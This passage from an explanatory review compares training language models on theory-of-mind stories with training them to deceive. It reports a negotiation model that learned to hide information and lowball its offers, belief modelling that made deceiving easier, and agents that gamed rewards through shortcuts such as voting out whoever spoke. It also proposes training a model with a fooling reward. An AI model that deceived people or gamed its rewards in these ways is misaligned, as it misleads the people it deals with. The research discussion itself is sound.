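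Hua and colleagues' model isn't a purely honest alternative to deception training, because it represents one side in a negotiation and can gain by hiding information. After training, 78% of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, compared with 3% before. But the researchers rewarded it for good agreements, not for creating false beliefs. Its skills transferred mainly between tasks with a similar structure, which suggests that interaction alone doesn't guarantee general learning.

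### Stories as an alternative to deception training

Training on stories takes few resources. A program can write the questions and check the answers, so the training doesn't require a partner or a judge, both of which Xiao and colleagues used to train their defenders. Lu and colleagues trained their models on 3,200 questions with four graphics processors.

Story training also gives the model no practice at misleading people and no reward for doing so. Some Hi-ToM stories involve deception, but the model only answers questions about it, much like the children who discussed bluffs in Gao and colleagues' lessons. Better belief modelling could still make a model more effective at deceiving when someone tells it to, as happened with Xiao and colleagues' belief-accuracy reward.

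The main weakness of training on stories is that a fixed set gives a model thousands of chances to find a rule like the one that solves Hi-ToM. An adaptive opponent can make such a rule fail, but interactive training has its own shortcuts. Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates learned to vote out whoever spoke, and one of Xiao and colleagues' defenders learned to ask questions constantly. Interactive training discourages shortcuts only if the model's partners vary and respond to what it does.

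Stories also leave out part of the skill. The narrator reports everything relevant, so the model never has to ask what someone knows or notice from a reply that they have misunderstood. Deception training can give the model practice at this, but so can any honest task with a partner whose knowledge is hidden. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot project, suggests a way to bring stories closer to such situations by turning recorded failures in multi-agent AI systems into training questions about another agent's state.

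For now, story training has better evidence of transfer than deception training. Zhong and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning on one clean dataset improved results on two others, whereas Xiao and colleagues tested their models only within the game. But none of the story studies included a copy of the model trained to deceive. To compare the two methods directly, researchers could train one copy of a model with Xiao and colleagues' fooling reward and another on stories without known shortcuts, then test both on Ackerman's team game, which neither would have practised.
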